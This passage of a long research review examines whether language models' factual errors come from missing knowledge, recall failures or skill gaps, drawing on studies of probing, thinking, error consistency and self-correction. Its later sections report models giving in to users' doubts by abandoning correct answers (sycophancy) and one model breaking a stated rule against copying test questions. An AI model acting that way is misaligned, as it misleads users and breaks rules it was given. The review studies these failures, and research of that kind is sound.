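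Real guesses probably fall between these extremes. Rewording a question changes some of a model's answers, so they are not all fixed. But the footballer's name stays in the reworded question, and so does any clue it gives. Asking more often won't expose a guess that the model repeats every time. Harding and Sharadin's test for coincidence is more useful here. A researcher can replace the player with one who has a similar name but comes from Milan, and see whether the model still says "Rome".

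## Are facts missing or only hard to recall?

A model that gets every rewording of a question wrong may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it from text so unlike the questions that none of them brings out the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing each fact both in the passage where a model probably learned it and in ordinary questions. They concluded that the strongest models had learned nearly all the facts, and that most of their errors were recall failures, or wrong answers about facts that a model can reproduce in another context.

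### The WikiProfile test

Calderon and colleagues built their test, WikiProfile, from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out facts that seemed hard to guess and wrote questions about them. It then used web searches to discard questions with more than one right answer. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the remaining 2,150 facts, collecting eight answers to each question.

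One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers test whether a model has "encoded" such a fact, meaning stored it in its weights, by showing it the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. The model completes the sentence in one task and answers a question about it in the other. The researchers do not let it think first, because thinking might let it work out an answer it had not stored. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's answers are right on at least one task.

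The standard for "knowing" a fact is much stricter. The model no longer sees the passage and must answer four questions: two wordings of a direct question (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two of a reversed one (which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?). It must answer each question correctly more than half the time. The researchers run the questions with and without thinking, then sort each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile.

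| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that answers all four Oasis questions straight away belongs in the top row. Another model might complete the passage but name the wrong band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. It belongs in the second row if thinking corrects the answer and in the third if it does not. A model that can neither complete the passage nor answer the questions has probably never learned the fact. A model in the last row fails to complete the passage but works out the answer by thinking, perhaps because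 it knows that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models tested had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, though, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 per cent of all the facts, and GPT-5 34 per cent, despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of such facts in the models trained to think.

In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model was much better than the smallest at recalling facts it had encoded, although Calderon and colleagues argue that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving recall. The smallest model could directly recall only about 6 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and the largest about 47 per cent. Of all the facts tested, the share that were encoded but never recalled still rose with size, from 13 to 32 per cent, because the largest model had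 encoded more facts.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap between storing and knowing, because a model is counted as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing any task, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two tasks 99 per cent of the time but all four only 66 per cent of the time. The model would then appear unable to recall about a third of the facts it had encoded, even though the passage made no difference to its performance.

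Real results are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller than this. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which require the same answer as the passage. GPT-5 got both wordings right for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, so it failed to recall 17 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent when the reversed questions also count. The recall problem is real, but about half of it depends on whether a model is also expected to answer reversed questions about a fact.

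### Rare facts and reversed questions

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia articles. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones, but of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. However, popular facts had less room to improve, and thinking recovered a larger share of the failures on them, about 73 per cent compared with 55 per cent for rare facts.

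*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities so that the models could not have seen the facts before. Some training sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others put the description first. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) noted that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens.

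In WikiProfile, GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts, but it could answer reversed questions about only 74 per cent. When given four options to choose from, however, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

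Multiple choice is weak evidence for this, because a model can check each option in the direction it learned. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that has learned only that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson can recall him from the band's name. It can also rule out Friends Again, which the question mentions. So a correct answer shows that the model has stored something about the pair, but not that it has learned to get from the bassist to the band.

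Thinking may help in a similar way, by letting a model list possible answers and check them. It reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. If a model fails only the reversed question, the fact is in its weights in at least one direction. Whether the error is a recall failure or a knowledge gap depends on whether learning a fact means learning it both ways. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40 to 50 per cent of the facts counted as unknown, so this distinction affects much of the total.

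### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

A model's internal activity gives another way to look for facts that do not appear in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to each question and added the right one if it was missing. A probe, trained on other questions, then scored every answer from the model's internal values. For each question they calculated

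*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A model has "hidden knowledge" if *K* is higher when calculated from the model's internal activity than from any score based on its output probabilities.

For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Its probability of replying "True" when asked whether each answer was true ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, including those with "Volvo Buses", which the model had not produced once in 1,000 tries.

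On average, *K* was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best output score, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. With repeated sampling alone, these facts would be classed as missing. But the models never gave a right answer to 56 per cent of the questions, and for most of these the probe did not rank the right answer first either, so many of the facts may really have been missing.

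*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output scores. In a controlled test of telling valid answers from invalid ones, models' preference for "yes" over "no" scored between 0.887 and 0.980, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probing the model's internal state raised the score by 0.076 for a model with 600 million weights but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models mostly ranked the answers well, but their threshold for saying "yes" was in the wrong place.

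Gekhman and colleagues had included a similar measure, the probability of "True", and their probe still did better, so the two studies' results conflict on how much knowledge only a probe can find. The critique also reports that ten surface features of an answer can predict its correctness on new data as well as a probe does. If so, some of the probe's success may not come from knowledge of the fact. Neither objection removes the difference between recognising an answer and producing it, since a model may rank answers well when asked about them and still fail to produce the right one.

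A hint can test whether a fact is missing or only hard to recall, without looking inside the model. People with a word on the tip of their tongue often find it when they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Even with one-token answers excluded, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

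The hint might help a model guess. Anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could reasonably guess "Paris". Sok and colleagues therefore compared each correct start with a wrong one that led to the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability, such as "L" for London. They used questions for which the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. Four models changed their answers about as often after either hint, but continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

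That is evidence of some stored knowledge, but not of much. If a model always favoured the right start when it knew the fact and otherwise favoured one at random, it would need to know only 20 to 33 per cent of the answers to produce these figures. Guessing may therefore have helped with many of the corrections on these questions. When Llama 3.1 8B had to search for a start without a hint, it usually remained more confident in its own wrong one.

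### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking can help a model answer a question such as where a band first played, even though there is nothing to calculate. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with thinking on and off, giving them up to 100 tries at each question. With thinking on, the models gave right answers that they did not otherwise produce, and in some cases the share of questions with at least one right answer nearly doubled. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from recall.

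To find out what the thinking contributed, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the percentage of right answers on two sets of questions. The last row includes only thinking that mentioned related facts, where all of those facts were correct.

| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6 | 45.7 |
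| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Thinking with only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The filler gave most of the benefit on a single try, although it contained no information about the question. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain did not come just from switching the thinking mode on. The model apparently used the extra tokens for more computation before it answered. This is good evidence that the weights already held information the model could not recall without that computation, though some of the computation may have improved its guesses instead. Filler stopped helping beyond a certain length and never matched ordinary thinking over many tries.

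The content of thinking also helps, by bringing related facts into the text. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". When it thought, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. It again named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, these facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

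The model supplies these facts itself, so some are wrong, and the wrong ones can make the answer worse. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 per cent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 32.2 per cent when at least one was invented. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

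Calderon and colleagues offer further evidence that thinking helps models recall facts. In models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent, which suggests that it did not help just by varying the answers and so giving a model more chances to be right. It also recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded, but less than 20 per cent of those it had not encoded. The comparison is rough for the strongest models, since Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts.

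A model's usual reasoning is not necessarily the best kind for recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to think step by step improves their factual recall, although they need no such instruction for mathematics. A model that fails to recall a fact with its usual reasoning may therefore still have it stored.

### Does the passage give the answer away?

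The claim that models have encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts depends on the test that uses the original passage, and a passage can help a model guess. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that added text improved the answers of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, mainly when the text contained the answer or enough clues to reconstruct it. The passage about Love and Money names the other three founders and their instruments before breaking off at the word "bassist", so it offers more clues than the direct question does.

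Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by having an AI model reject unsuitable facts, including those that the passage made too easy. The model discarded nearly two-thirds of the candidates at one stage, but this filtering relied on its judgement and did not measure how often guesses succeed. The smallest Gemma model passed the test on only 14 per cent of facts, so most answers are not obvious from the passage, but larger models are probably better at guessing. Testing models on events too recent to be in their training data would give an estimate of the guess rate, as it would for reworded questions.

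The objection matters little for facts that a model recalls with thinking, because the model has answered all four questions without seeing the passage. It mainly affects facts that the model reproduced only in the passage. If every fact in the third row of the first table were a lucky guess, the share of missing facts would rise from 1.6 to 12.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 4.0 to 16.2 per cent for GPT-5. Even then, the facts that each model could recall only by thinking would outnumber those it had never learned. Failed recall would still explain most of the errors made without thinking, but no longer most of the errors that remain with thinking.

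### Why rewording seems to make no difference

Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. They found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons across models and question types, and concluded that phrasing was not a factor. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that paraphrases often turn a wrong answer into a right one.

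Both results can be true, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models and compared each model's original answer with its most common result across wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, but the grade changed on 16.5 per cent of questions. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also found changes in both directions, and suggests that the overall effect depends on how well the original wording matched the model's training text.

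Sometimes the changes do not cancel out. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two models with about 7 billion weights by 6 to 10 percentage points on a set of science questions. A model may have seen the original wording of a widely used test in training, whereas WikiProfile compares two newly written versions.

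WikiProfile counts a fact as known only if a model passes both wordings of the question, so rewording can lower the count even when average accuracy stays the same. If a model fails on a different 10 per cent of facts with each wording, its accuracy is 90 per cent for both, but 20 per cent of the facts count as unknown. The 104 comparisons therefore do not rule out wording as a cause of recall failures. To find out, the researchers would need to report how often a model passed one wording and failed the other.

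### Facts outside Wikipedia

Facts from Wikipedia are among those a language model is most likely to have stored, because the articles are public and other websites repeat much of what they contain. WikiProfile also uses only the articles' opening sections, and even its "rare" facts are about subjects that have an article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for other material.

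For facts that appear in only a few documents, such as the details of a local court case, the share that a model never learned could be far higher than 2 to 5 per cent. GPT-4.1 had encoded 95.6 per cent of the WikiProfile facts and knew 66.1 per cent without thinking, but in Faghih and colleagues' study it correctly answered only 38.3 per cent of the harder questions in SimpleQA. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other SimpleQA facts were missing, and SimpleQA has no original passages that could be used to test for encoding.

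## Do repetition and self-correction tell the two kinds apart?

Corder expected errors to recur, and mistakes to be irregular and easy for the speaker to correct. Researchers have looked for both signs in language models.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They wanted to know whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. In most tests they put each question to a model at least 30 times, then split its error into two parts:

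error = bias² + variance

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how far its individual answers are from that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call incoherence:

incoherence = variance / error

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0. The closer its incoherence is to 1, the less its errors have in common.

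High incoherence is not a reliable sign of performance slips, even though bias resembles Corder's systematic errors and variance resembles his unsystematic mistakes. A small example shows why.

### Four ways to get a capital city wrong

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen city and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). One model has never learned the capital and picks each of the three wrong cities equally often. Its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With squared distances, one of several formulas that Hägele and colleagues use, this gives

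bias² = (1 − 0)² + 3 × (0 − ⅓)² = 4/3

variance = (1 − ⅓)² + 2 × (0 − ⅓)² = 2/3

incoherence = (2/3) / (4/3 + 2/3) = 1/3

The table compares this model with three others.

| What the model has learned | What it answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the capital | Always Sydney | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Not the capital | Sydney, Melbourne and Perth equally often | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
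| The capital, but a more familiar city always displaces it | Always Sydney | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The capital | Canberra nine times in ten, otherwise Sydney | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The two models that always answer "Sydney" get identical scores however often the question is repeated, although only one of them lacks the fact. A researcher has to change the question to tell them apart, for example by using a passage in which "Canberra" is the natural next word. Corder's sign is also misleading for the model whose guesses vary, because its answers are irregular even though it has never learned the capital.

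High incoherence has a plainer meaning. If a model is right a share *p* of the time and gives each wrong answer *i* a share *q*ᵢ of the time, then

incoherence = 1 − [(1 − *p*)² + Σ *q*ᵢ²] / [2(1 − *p*)]

This figure always lies between *p* and (1 + *p*)/2. A model that is never right therefore stays below one half, however much its guesses vary, and a model right nine times in ten scores at least 0.9. So a high figure on a single question mostly means that the model sometimes gets it right. It doesn't show whether the model knows the answer or guesses well.

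The figure also depends on the formula. For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of error, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On that measure, the scattered guesses about Australia score about 0.63 instead of 0.33. They report similar trends with all their formulas, but a single figure means little without the formula used to calculate it.

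Corder's idea of a systematic error also covered more than repeated wrong answers to one question. A learner who says "cans", "wills" and "mays" applies one wrong rule to several verbs. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people's mistakes cluster in this way around subjects they know poorly, while a model's are spread almost at random. They offer no measurements, but if they are right, looking for clusters of related errors would be a weaker test of competence in models than in people.

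### What long reasoning does to errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as self-preservation. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer, and on software tasks where they took more actions.

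Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were still less consistent with each other than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument can make more answer options look defensible than a short one, so answers from long attempts might vary more whichever model is answering. This is plausible, and the comparison within questions does not rule it out. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. Some attempts may run long because the model is already having trouble.

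The results on model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger ones came closer to the target, but variance made up more of their remaining error.

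The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied under the post that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. However, one of those two was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by how intelligent and coherent they seemed, so it measured opinions rather than errors. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent, which is fair.

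The post's other objection, which matters more for diagnosis, is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to do the wrong thing. The small models that missed the lowest point lacked the ability to do the task; they were not pursuing some other goal. In reply, one researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measures. That name makes it clearer that the measure describes a pattern of answers without identifying its cause. A wrong answer that repeats across samples may come from a knowledge gap, a recall failure or a trained habit.

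Scattered errors can have several causes too. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that many occur because a model loses track of something it read thousands of tokens earlier. The post proposes repeating that information just before the model has to act. If the model then acts correctly, it already had the ability. This is a better test than asking the model the same question again, because it changes one suspected cause and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter, but gives no results. Keeping track of information during a long task is also arguably a skill in itself.

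Repetition is better for correcting errors than for identifying their kind. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Averaging or voting would therefore correct the model that usually says "Canberra", but not either of the two models that always say "Sydney".

### Asking a model to check its work

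In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems and answered again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 89.0. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent.

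Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that these studies used the answer key to stop the process as soon as a model was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7 per cent on the everyday questions. But a self-correction test is supposed to measure whether a model can work out for itself which answers to reconsider, and using the key removes that task. Simple voting did better without a key. Taking the most common of nine answers raised a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent on the mathematics problems.

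Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. After one review, Llama 2's mathematics score fell from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0 per cent when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. A model that fails this kind of test may have the right answer but lack the skill to check it, just as Corder's learners might know a form and still overlook a slip.

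### Errors in a user's message and in the model's own reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models can't correct an error or merely don't, by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model tells the user that the answer is 2 but doesn't correct the 3 in its own reply.

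Tsui tested 14 models without special training in reasoning on 2,047 such errors, from trivial questions to mathematics with many steps. The measure compares how often a model still reaches the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error / success after a user's error)

The average was 64.5 per cent. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28 per cent of the same errors in its own replies.

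Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included self-corrections reduced it by 76.0 per cent. More than 98 per cent of these examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so they probably did not teach the model the mathematics needed for the test. These results are strong evidence that the models could already correct many of the planted errors.

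This doesn't show that most of a model's own errors are slips, because Tsui planted the errors, and a model may find planted errors easier to spot than its own. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They could therefore have caught at least that share when they made the errors. The rest may be competence failures, or errors that the models overlooked both in their own output and in the user's message.

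The design also changes more than the apparent source of the error. A user's message calls for a reply, while a finished answer gives the model a reason to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these effects. They may help explain why *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite result. In that study, models without special reasoning training often recovered from errors that the researchers had planted in their unfinished reasoning.

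### Models trained to reason

Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Much of their advantage seems to come from a tendency to recheck their answers. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from planted errors 57 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent when "Wait" was added. DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason, recovered 91 per cent of the time.

However, rechecking an answer seldom changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked each point where eight reasoning models reached a possible answer while thinking through mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent of the later checks confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually under 2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Everything after the first answer used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

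These figures make self-correction look rarer than it is, because many of the confirmed answers were already right. If 70 per cent of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3 points means checking fixes about one wrong answer in ten, after subtracting any right answers it changes to wrong ones.

Models can also correct an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right final answer to school mathematics problems in 55 to 78 per cent of cases while a planted error remained in their thinking. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent. A researcher who counted only open corrections would badly underestimate what these models can do.

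More recent work suggests that whether self-correction helps depends as much on the task as on the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers to two very different tests. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to make each of several statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The other used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of each kind of change.

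| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers lost | Expert questions: wrong answers fixed | Expert questions: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the expert questions) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

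On the puzzle, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. They could evidently distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although some corrections may have come simply from answering a second time. On the expert questions, four of the five models lost most of their right answers. These four had scored only 9.5 to 16.5 per cent at first, so many of those answers were probably guesses, and replacing one guess with another is little evidence of a model's knowledge.

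An instruction to reflect may not help when a task has no simple check. In the open-ended tasks of *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models did somewhat better after reflecting, but 85 per cent of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. In one case, o4-mini mentioned a rule against copying existing test questions in its reasoning, but still chose an existing question. Repeated failures like this look like Corder's errors, yet the model had access to the rule. It may have been unable to apply the rule reliably, which would make this a skill gap.

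Correction rates also depend on which errors a model makes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that the stronger model avoids easy errors, so the only ones it makes are hard to fix. A low correction rate is therefore not good evidence that a model is bad at checking.

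### Why "Are you sure?" can undo a right answer

Asking a model "Are you sure?" seems to be a natural test of self-correction, because the question does not identify what is wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models this question after each had answered 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Separately, they told the models "You are wrong!", whether or not this was true.

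| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": fixed | "Are you sure?": lost | "You are wrong!": fixed | "You are wrong!": lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned few of its right answers when asked, but 71 per cent when told it was wrong. Since neither challenge contained any information about the problem, these models were responding to the way the user expressed doubt.

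Saadat and Nemzer attribute this to training that rewards replies people like. Human graders sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, so a model can learn to give way when a user objects, which is called sycophancy. Many of the lost answers would then result from a trained habit instead of ordinary slips. But some may have been lucky guesses that the model had little basis for in the first place.

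A user's doubt can reasonably lower a model's confidence, because people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and users ask "Are you sure?" three times as often after a wrong answer. When a user asks, the chance that the answer is right falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or about 57 per cent, so the original answer is still more likely to be right than all the alternatives together.

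A model's thinking can show that it had the right answer when it gave in to an objection. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models whose thinking stayed correct under repeated objections while their final answers became wrong. The evidence comes mostly from one model family, Qwen3, and relies on another AI model's judgement of which answer the thinking supported. Where that judgement is correct, missing knowledge cannot explain the wrong answer.

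Challenging a model more times does not make the test more reliable. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), some models gave up right answers after simple questioning, saying things such as "let me reconsider". Over eight rounds of challenges, Claude 4.5 switched back and forth between answers in 94 conversations, so a researcher who stopped at a different round could have reached a different diagnosis.

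Tests of self-correction need to challenge right answers in exactly the same words as wrong ones. On a true-or-false test, a model that changed its answer whenever someone questioned it would correct every error but also lose every right answer, and a researcher who challenged only the wrong answers would miss those losses. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 23 per cent of its wrong answers and changed only 1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so its corrections are some evidence that it could recognise its errors. GPT-5.2 corrected 9 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 54 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so its corrections are very little evidence of this. Tests of whether models admit to omissions when asked need the same control.

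Researchers also need to know how often answers change without any challenge. They can ask the original question again in a new conversation, or ask for a second attempt without suggesting that anything is wrong. If this corrects as many wrong answers as a challenge does, the improvement comes from trying again.

A model could pass the control on right answers by never changing any answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures two kinds of change separately: giving up a right answer after an objection that contains no new information, and correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. If a model does neither, keeping a wrong answer after "Are you sure?" does not show that it lacks the right one.

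## Is the skill missing or misapplied?

Repeating a question or asking a model to check its answer tests the whole answer at once. When a question takes several steps, researchers can learn more by testing each step separately.

Reading the model's working is quicker but less conclusive. For *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and label the first major error in each. The labels fell into 17 categories, such as "Computation Error" and "Factual Error". In terms of Corder's procedure, a label like this describes the error without explaining it. It doesn't show whether a model that miscalculated a sum would get the same sum right nine times out of ten or never.

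### Testing the parts

Much like the questions about Marie Curie's age, a fuller test has three parts: recalling the facts alone, performing the operation with the facts supplied, and answering the whole question. The table shows what a wrong answer to the whole question probably means.

| Facts alone | Operation, with the facts supplied | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Misapplication (a performance slip) |
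| Wrong | Right | Knowledge gap or recall failure |
| Right | Wrong | Skill gap |
| Wrong | Wrong | Trouble with both the facts and the skill |

A model counts as right here only if it is reliably right over several fresh conversations. Models that define a concept correctly but cannot apply it, as in the work on Potemkin understanding, would show the pattern of a skill gap.

Suppose a question describes a physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the correct answer is Witten, but the model outputs Einstein.

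A researcher first asks, in separate conversations, whether each man won the prize. If the model answers no for Einstein, it lacks that fact or cannot recall it. If it gets both facts right, the researcher supplies a profile of each man, including his awards, and asks the original question again. If the answer is still Einstein, the model probably cannot apply the condition "never received". If the answer changes to Witten, the model has the facts and can use them, so its original answer looks like a misapplication.

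### Right about the facts, wrong about the scientist

That question comes from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), who wrote 2,925 like it. (This is Yangfan Hu, not the Jennifer Hu of the grammar studies.) They searched the profiles of 9,090 scientists for pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both and added one fact that ruled out one of them.

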